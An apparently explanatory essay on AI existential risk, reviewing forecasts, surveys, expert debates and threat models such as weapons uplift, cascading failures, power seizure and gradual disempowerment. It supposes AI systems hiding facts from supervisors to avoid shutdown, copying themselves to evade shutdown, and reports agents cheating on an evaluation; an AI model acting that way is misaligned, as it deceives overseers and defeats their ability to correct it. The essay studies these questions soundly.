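The usual defense is the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief, so it can apply to an event that has never happened. On this view, beliefs should obey the laws of probability and change with the evidence. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, should raise the figure to about 9.5%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the starting probability, so two people can apply it correctly and still disagree widely.

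Bayesians also argue that refusing to state a number doesn't avoid relying on one. Suppose the $10 billion program would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. By the present-lives calculation, rejecting it as a waste of money makes sense only if the risk over the decade is below about 1 in 9,400. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued similarly in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that politicians who debate these risks already assume the risks are large enough to matter, and that explicit numbers make it easier to see where people disagree.

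Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory, or on personal judgment. Astronomers can count craters on the moon to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but there is no record of past extinctions caused by AI and no accepted theory of how one would occur. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and there is no good way to check whether anyone's judgment is reliable for events this rare.

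A common way of scoring forecasts, by the square of the error, barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01% has a penalty of 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one forecast was a hundred times higher than the other. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions may not help to identify the better estimate either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk among participants in the largest tournament on the subject.

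Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced the median estimate of 5%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully, and wanted funding for research that would do so. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction included no explanation of how it would happen.

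Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. That is a good reason to ask, but the 5% is evidence of researchers' opinions, not a measurement of the risk. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions doesn't apply to the extinction questions, which didn't require anyone to assume that such machines will exist. But his refusal suggests that some skeptics are missing from the results.

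### One in fifty or one in thirty million

The Forecasting Research Institute's own surveys provide the best evidence that these numbers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Their estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

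It isn't clear which answer is closer to what respondents believe. Many people have little experience with small probabilities and may say 2% when they mean "very unlikely". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. But the list of probabilities may have made the answers too low. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained.

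Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Rodriguez first put the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as roughly correct. One guess is too little to generalize from, but researchers can run the same test on many risks with known frequencies to learn which format works best.

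At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. In a discussion below *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of its employees expected them to be less sensitive to the format, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

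The present-lives calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. It uses four estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, all from the institute's 2022 tournament and the related public surveys, and spreads each evenly over the period. The table shows how much of the risk a $10 billion program would have to remove to be worth its cost.

| Who answered | Median chance by 2100 | Chance per decade | Share of the risk to remove |
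|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.39% | 0.3% |
| Public, answering in percentages | 2% | 0.26% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.05% | 2% |
| Public, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 234 million | Not worthwhile even if it removed all of it |

The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but the program looks worthwhile on either estimate if it can remove a few percent of the risk. If the true figure were 1 in 30 million, the program would cost about 2,500 times what it was worth. Governments therefore need some reason to think that the risk is not thousands of times smaller than experts say, but they don't need a precise p(doom). Evidence about how AI systems behave can provide that reason better than another poll can. A costly measure such as a long pause would need a much more reliable estimate.

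### The charge of distraction

Many critics object less to the probability assigned to AI catastrophe than to the attention the subject gets. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment, politics and institutions that any future AI would depend on. They argue that calculated probabilities give speculation an "aura of perceived objectivity". They also argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to a speculative future is taken from other problems, such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Van Erven likewise called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems.

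Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. This is good evidence that worrying about catastrophe doesn't simply reduce ordinary readers' worry about immediate harms. It doesn't show how legislatures with time for only one AI bill, or foundations with fixed budgets, divide their attention and money between the two.

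The objection is about priorities. The risk of extinction could be real even if talking about it drew money away from work on discrimination. Similarly, a program can pass a cost-benefit test even if some other use of the money would do more good. Grace thinks the different concerns add up to a general reason to be careful with AI.

### What economists and philosophers share

Economists and philosophers largely agree that the deaths of billions of living people would be a catastrophe, and that a small chance of a very large loss can justify spending money to prevent it. These two premises are enough for Shulman and Thornley's argument, provided that the risk is not minuscule and the spending works. Economists routinely put a dollar value on lives. Some philosophers object, but they seldom conclude that governments should spend less on saving people.

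Economists and philosophers agree much less about how to value the future. Discounting is standard in economics, although economists dispute the rate. Many philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is bad if future people never exist. Some academics defend the claim that the far future should outweigh nearly everything else, but many of them have close ties to effective altruism.

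Most economists and many philosophers accept subjective probabilities in principle. They can do so without trusting any particular p(doom) estimate, and quoting one as a guide to policy is still far more common in the alignment community than in either field.

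## Arguments that do not need misaligned superintelligence

Someone can doubt that AI will ever have goals of its own and still expect it to cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, lists the premises of each argument and the main objections to it in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

| Argument | Central claim |
|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI with goals incompatible with human welfare becomes powerful enough to achieve them |
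| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate humans |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions than people, who hand over most decisions and lose control of the future |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic |
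| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies the kind of competition that leaves everyone worse off |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world greatly, and great changes bring great risks |
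| Expert opinion | Well-placed groups give a substantial probability to extinction or disempowerment |

Of AI Impacts' ten arguments, only the one about competent non-aligned agents has an explicit premise that people will fail to give AI goals compatible with human welfare. But the arguments overlap. Three of them (non-aligned agents, second species and inferiority) assume that AI will surpass people, and both arguments about losing control assume that a future people don't control will probably be bad. The argument from expert opinion describes no danger of its own. AI Impacts acknowledges that the arguments often share scenarios and evidence. This matters when adding up the risks, because ten independent dangers with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one disaster, while ten descriptions of a single such danger would still give 5%.

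Four arguments avoid most of the disputed claims about AI's goals. They concern weapons, failures in critical systems, seizures of power and a gradual loss of human influence.

### Destructive weapons

The argument from misuse has four premises:

1. Some weapons, such as engineered pathogens, could kill a large share of humanity.
2. AI will help people develop these weapons, or enable many more people to make them.
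3. Someone who can make such a weapon will use it.
4. Defenses will fail to contain the harm.

An AI that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous enough for this argument. Biosecurity specialists, who work on preventing natural and deliberate outbreaks, already worry about how many people can make a pathogen. Suppose that each year, one in a million of the people able to make one would use it in an attack. If 1,000 people could make one, there would be about one attack every thousand years, but if ten million could, there would be about ten a year.

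There is good evidence that AI has knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Those safeguards don't cover specialized AI tools for biology, and a survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

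But answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Someone making a pathogen also needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and some experts think these remain serious obstacles for novices. Early studies found that AI gave people little or no advantage over the internet alone, but a more recent one found that it helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the few existing studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both.

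Developers still rely partly on tests of planning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether its model helped novices more than a rival model did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The participants did no laboratory work, so the trial could not show whether their plans would succeed. Tests can also make models look safer than they are. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that testing isolated answers probably underestimates how much a model can help over a long conversation.

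Biosecurity researchers widely accept that AI makes some steps in making a biological weapon easier. The stronger claim, that AI will let novices make a weapon capable of killing a large share of humanity, remains unproven. The argument also assumes that someone would want to use such a weapon, and AI Impacts objects that people don't necessarily use a catastrophic technology just because it exists.

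### Failures in critical systems

An accident requires only misplaced trust:

1. People will rely on AI to run systems that keep many people alive, such as power grids and hospitals.
2. AI will sometimes fail in ways its developers cannot predict.
3. Some failures will spread to other systems or happen in many places at once.
4. People will be unable to take over or make repairs before a very large number die.

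Safety engineers and network scientists have long studied how small failures spread. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the examples of a power station whose failure brings down a whole grid and a trading error that sets off a chain of automated trades. AI could make simultaneous failures more likely because many organizations may use the same model. Suppose ten power grids each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail that day is 1 in 10²⁰ if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 1% if all ten depend on the same faulty model.

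The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that AI agents built on the same model may fail together, but says there is little evidence of this from systems in use. It also finds that no combination of existing methods makes AI reliable enough for the most critical uses. People may also become worse at taking over from AI. After several months of using AI to help find tumors, doctors in one study were about 6% worse at finding them without it.

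A company that sees its AI system fail every week won't put it in charge of a power grid, which partly limits the danger from unreliable AI. A system that works for years and then fails in a situation nobody tested is riskier. Even then, most failures would be local, and engineers would eventually restore the power. This argument therefore strongly supports a forecast of deadly accidents, such as the 62% chance that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave to a major harmful event by 2050. It would support a forecast of billions of deaths only if a failure could spread faster than people can repair the damage, or could start a nuclear war.

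### Seizing and keeping power

The argument about power begins with the fact that even a dictator needs help:

1. Anyone who wants to rule a country today needs many soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.
2. AI will be able to replace most of these people and will obey whoever controls it.
3. A small group will gain control of such AI, and nobody else will be able to stop them.
4. The group will use it to seize power or to make its existing power impossible to challenge.

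This argument is strongest if alignment succeeds in making AI do what its controllers want, because a dictator would have little use for an army of disobedient machines. People who reject the misalignment argument because they expect training to produce obedient AI therefore have more reason to worry about this one. About three-quarters of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more resources devoted to preventing such takeovers.

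Political scientists have studied coups for decades, and their research shows that rulers both need armed forces and fear them. Some rulers divide their forces among rival organizations so that no commander can easily take over. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on this research and argues that dividing control of AI would offer similar protection only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovery.

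Elected leaders who gradually expand their own powers now erode democracy more often than coups do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that modern authoritarian governments last by combining subtle manipulation with targeted repression. AI could help with both by producing propaganda and monitoring opponents.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a group might get so far ahead that no one could effectively resist it. If growth keeps accelerating, even a small lead becomes enormous. For example, a country's output might double in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, while a second country follows the same path one year behind. The leader's output would be 5% larger at the start, twice as large after 19 years, and eleven times as large about eleven months later. With steady growth, the leader would stay the same percentage ahead.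 This route to power therefore depends on a sharp acceleration in growth, which most economists don't expect.

A head of state with an automated army does not need such acceleration, because they have to overpower only their own citizens and could use AI that other countries already have. The hardest premise to defend in this case is that nobody in the country can stop them. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies may have their own AI, and the military may refuse to install weapons that one person controls.

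AI Impacts also objects that the argument applies to anything that gives people more power. But a ruler who buys tanks still needs crews to drive them, and the crews can refuse. If AI removes the need for crews, it removes a protection that earlier weapons left in place.

### A gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose power without any person or machine trying to take it. In outline:

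1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on human work and cooperation.
2. AI will become better or cheaper than people at most of this work, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. As these systems come to depend less on people, they will respond less to what people want.
4. When people lose influence over one system, they will find it harder to control the others.
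5. Eventually, people will have too little influence to reverse the process.

For more than a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers as pay. Workers spend much of that money, so companies have a reason to make what people want. Governments also depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people at least as much as voting does, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

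The closest existing examples are what political scientists call rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar resources. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to share power with them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that AI could have the same effect. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent oil money on jobs and services while allowing citizens little political power. These countries are therefore better evidence that people could lose influence than that they would become poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, so losing influence isn't inevitable either.

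Voters might prevent it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, replies that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute wealth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution may create another problem, because citizens would depend more on a government that supports everyone who has lost their job to AI, while the government would depend less on them. Elections might continue while officials rely on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws.

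Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios like this include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process, such as protests, political movements and open conflict. Jedlička considers it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as likely. However, workers have often won concessions by threatening to strike, and that threat weakens as AI replaces them. Whether opposition succeeds might therefore depend on whether it comes before people have lost most of their bargaining power.

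Kasirzadeh also describes a gradual process, but one that ends in collapse. No single harm would be existential, but each makes the next one harder to survive. In a scenario set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure devices have weakened society. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

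One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the worldwide disruption from COVID-19 showed. But most economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies cannot recover from them.

### The case made to governments and scientists

People who want to persuade a general audience often present several of these arguments together. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper published in *Science* in 2024, warns of terrorism, mass manipulation and AI controlled by a few powerful actors. It also argues that AI could gain influence without scheming, because companies and armies that pay for human checks on its decisions may lose to competitors that don't. The paper's 25 authors include the historian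 Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, as well as many machine-learning researchers.

Much of the paper's account of how people might permanently lose control still relies on misalignment, since it describes AI systems that pursue undesirable goals and prevent people from intervening. Its proposals depend less on these claims. They would require developers of the most powerful systems to show that the risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do, and would bring strict rules into effect automatically once AI reached certain capability levels. A government that doubts AI will reach those levels would lose little by adopting these rules, because if it is right, the strictest ones will never apply.

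The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious. It makes no policy recommendations, and its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its senior advisers include Acemoglu, Narayanan and Dietterich, who have all expressed doubts about more dramatic claims, as well as Hinton and Russell. The report doesn't necessarily represent their views, but their participation suggests that people who disagree about extinction can work from the same evidence.

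Four of the report's eight sections on risks cover malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The others cover unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The report says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and it distinguishes AI that actively undermines oversight from people passively relying on AI too much. None of the eight sections is about a small group seizing power, but the report mentions that someone who tampered with a capable model might gain covert influence over its behavior, and that other researchers expect security measures to prevent this.

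### From catastrophe to permanent loss

These four arguments start from more familiar premises than the misalignment argument, but most of the support for them concerns disasters humanity could recover from. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. People live in many places and in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild.

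| Argument | Harm it most easily supports | What a permanent loss would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive weapons | An attack or pandemic that kills millions | No surviving group can ever recover |
| Failures in critical systems | Deadly blackouts and other accidents | Damage spreads so widely that people can never rebuild |
| Seizing power | A dictatorship in one country | The regime controls the whole world and outlasts its founders |
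| Gradual loss of influence | Weaker democracy and greater inequality | People can never regain control, in any country |

The extra premises in the arguments about weapons and accidents are mostly about survival and recovery. The argument about gradual loss of influence can again depend on premises about AI itself.

If AI did nearly all the paid work in a rich democracy, the government would collect most of its taxes from AI companies and might pay every citizen an income. People could be richer than ever while having less say in how the country uses its resources, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Someone who studies rentier states could find this plausible without having any opinion about AI's goals. Economists disagree about whether AI will do that much of the work. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, studies in the United States and Denmark had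 found no effect on overall employment by late 2025, although others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The loss isn't permanent yet, because citizens can protest or elect a different government. AI police might stop the protests, but someone has to give the police their orders. If officials or company owners do, a small group of people rules the country, and the argument becomes the one about seizing power. If nobody can change what the police do, people have lost control of the AI, and the argument needs the disputed premises about misaligned goals and failed correction.

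In a third possibility, the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, every AI obeys its own user but competition prevents anyone from changing course, much as countries can get stuck in an arms race that none of them wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes a loss of control that builds up from many local decisions to delegate, most of them sensible, and might become irreversible in extreme cases. This version doesn't need misaligned AI, but its premise about correction is very strong, because people would have to fail, forever and everywhere, to agree on a way out, even with obedient AI to help them negotiate and check that others keep their promises.

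Extinction requires further conditions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities. But if people own the land, rising prices make those owners richer, and they can keep enough land to feed themselves. For everyone to starve, people would have to lose their property as well as their jobs, and whatever took the property would have to keep using it in ways that benefit nobody. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. But an AI that holds on to resources while people starve is hard to distinguish from the misaligned, power-seeking AI that this argument was meant to avoid assuming.

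The extra steps can greatly lower the probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will take over most work, a 50% chance that people would then lose much of their political influence, a 20% chance that this loss would be permanent and worldwide, and a 10% chance that a permanent loss would end in extinction. They should put the chance of a serious loss of influence at 30%, of a permanent one at 6%, and of extinction by this route at 0.6%. These numbers are illustrative, but someone who accepted them would have a strong reason to protect democratic institutions even if they thought extinction very unlikely.

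## What happens when outsiders are shown the arguments

Most surveys record what people already think, so they don't show whether people outside the alignment community would accept a premise once they understood it. Researchers have tested this by explaining premises to AI specialists, forecasters and the general public, then asking what they think. The explanations have ranged from a single paragraph to eight weeks of debate.

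### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a supporter of AI safety research, interviewed 97 AI researchers individually. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented two arguments to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company.

The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For instance, someone might tell an AI to maximize profit without exploiting people, but researchers don't know how to turn the values behind that instruction into a formula. The instrumental-incentives argument, which described instrumental convergence without using the term, was that these systems will also be dangerous because they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. An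 AI might notice that its plans fail when people shut it down, and so leave awkward facts out of a memo that its supervisors have to approve.

| Argument | Gave an answer | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) |

Many researchers changed their answer as they talked. At least 18 called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, and at least 15 did the same with the incentives argument. Most accepted the alignment argument at some point, and most also rejected it at some point. At most 39% accepted it without ever calling it invalid. Both arguments are also fairly modest, because a system can be dangerous without threatening humanity.

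Of the 55 researchers who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. About half of the interviewees who were new to the term accepted the argument, and those who already knew the term were only slightly more likely to. This is good evidence that the modest version of the premise can win support outside the alignment community, although these researchers heard it from someone sympathetic to it.

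The most common objections were about training and correction. Some researchers expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, or testers to catch any faults before release. Others thought that imperfect alignment would be good enough, or pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Researchers mostly responded to the incentives argument by saying that developers would not design an objective that caused this problem, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen said they were more concerned about people misusing AI.

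Opinions seemed to vary by specialty. Researchers in computer vision tended to reject the alignment argument, while those in reinforcement learning tended to accept it. However, the groups were small, and the results depended on how the analysts sorted people into specialties. The share of deep-learning researchers who never accepted the alignment argument was 55% when the analysts used people's descriptions of their work in the interview, but 35% when they used Google Scholar profiles.

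Five or six months later, Gates asked 86 of the interviewees whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said yes, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, so the 51% doesn't measure how many were persuaded. About 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Some of the others may have accepted the argument later, or become surer that it was wrong.

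These interviews took place months before ChatGPT's release. About 22% of the researchers thought that people would never build AI with general abilities like a human's, most often because they couldn't foresee it from the progress at the time. That reason is much weaker after the results of 2026. The objections about testing and oversight have weakened less, because they are about how people will respond to capable AI rather than whether it will exist.

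### Readings for AI researchers

In a related pilot study, Gates and a colleague asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they were. Blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, scored highest. Pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith scored lowest, with Carlsmith's last, although both are popular with effective altruists.

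In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for material by AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. This is a problem for anyone presenting Carlsmith's argument to them, because setting out premises carefully is a philosophical approach.

The study didn't measure whether the readings changed anyone's mind. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could threaten human existence, so they may have scored well because they left out the controversial part. But a talk by Gates that dealt with existential risk throughout was among the next most popular, which suggests that the researchers would tolerate the subject if they liked the presentation. They may also have rated the talk generously because Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. The study also couldn't separate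 the effect of a text from that of its author's reputation, because it didn't present the same text under different names.

Field randomly assigned participants one of four readings and measured their beliefs before and after. One reading was an excerpt by Russell about alignment. Another was by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about several technologies, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a news article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as the control because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

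Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the control. The experts rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some experts were scathing. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a line on a graph into the future.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If answers vary by about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the uncertainty in the difference between two groups' averages is:

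standard error = 1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.36

By this measure, one text would have had to move its readers about 0.7 points further than another for the difference to stand out clearly. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading can detect smaller changes, but probably not very small ones. Dropouts may also have skewed the results, since people who found a text irritating may have been the first to leave. Like the interviews, this experiment came before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how experts would respond to the same arguments now.

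### Eight weeks of debate

Five minutes of reading may be too little to change an expert's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether much longer exposure to the arguments would. In its earlier tournament, AI experts and superforecasters had remained far apart on the risk of extinction, and the blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that many participants were new to the arguments and had too little time to absorb them.

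*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Effective altruists and staff at the project's funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had suggested the concerned experts, so the study was close to a direct test of how outsiders respond to the alignment community's arguments.

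Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
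| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics hardly changed their estimates. The concerned group lowered theirs by five percentage points, but not necessarily because of anything the skeptics said. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. This attention had made them more hopeful about correction.

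Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both also thought AI would very probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, so the broad form of the capability premise doesn't seem to explain it either. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become vastly more capable than people, how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, skeptics also tend to think the world is more resilient.

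It is not unusual for opponents to work together without changing their minds much. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars had usually run studies together to test their theories, and no experiment in 2023 could show whether AI would destroy humanity by 2100.

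### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked the participants to find "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these would have an answer by 2030. If a forecaster is consistent, their present estimate is an average of the estimates they would have after each possible answer:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

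U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and C is the event that the crux asks about. Suppose a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate should rise to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

Each person can name results that would change their mind and still expect their estimate, on average, to stay the same. Two people can expect their estimates to converge only if they disagree about how likely an event is or would react to it differently.

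One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if this happened, and concerned participants would become less worried if years of progress went by without it. But they expected the answer to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5, closing about 5% of the disagreement.

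The two groups mostly found different questions informative. For the concerned participants, these tended to be about progress in alignment research, and for the skeptics, about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The skeptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive and doubted that many-step reasoning was much use for predicting the future, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations. It would be worth asking them again after the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation rather than escape human control.

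Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. It also means that some opinions that look independent are partly based on each other.

The groups' starting assumptions may matter more than any single crux. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants began from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, such as those of large mammals on most continents. Neither assumption is obviously the right starting point, and after eight weeks of debate the participants had not agreed on a way to choose between them.

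### The thousand-year forecast

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%. One reason is that the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. The skeptics' answers about when AI would become the main force shaping the future fit this pattern, but the question was ambiguous. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the question didn't say whether people who follow good advice from AI count as displaced.

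The other reason is that the thousand-year question covered more outcomes. The forecast for 2100 covered existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The longer forecast also counted the death of half of humanity from misalignment, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. Because the period and the definition changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the agreement.

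Neither definition covers permanent disempowerment without such harms, so someone who shared the skeptics' 0.12% could still accept much of Carlsmith's argument.

Many skeptics also regarded their own low estimates as alarming. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". For deciding whether to spend money on safety, this agreement may matter more than the failure to converge on a number.

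### Ten arguments and a control

The public has spent much less time on the arguments than the forecasters did. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes AI Impacts' informal test of its ten arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest of which had 500 people. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a new estimate.

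The first poll followed each argument with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve left them unchanged. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments for the main poll, in which 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%, presumably percentage points.

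That effect is tiny and may not be real. In a group of 500, it amounts to about 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. The reversal in the first poll is harder to explain by chance, but that poll was small, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments.

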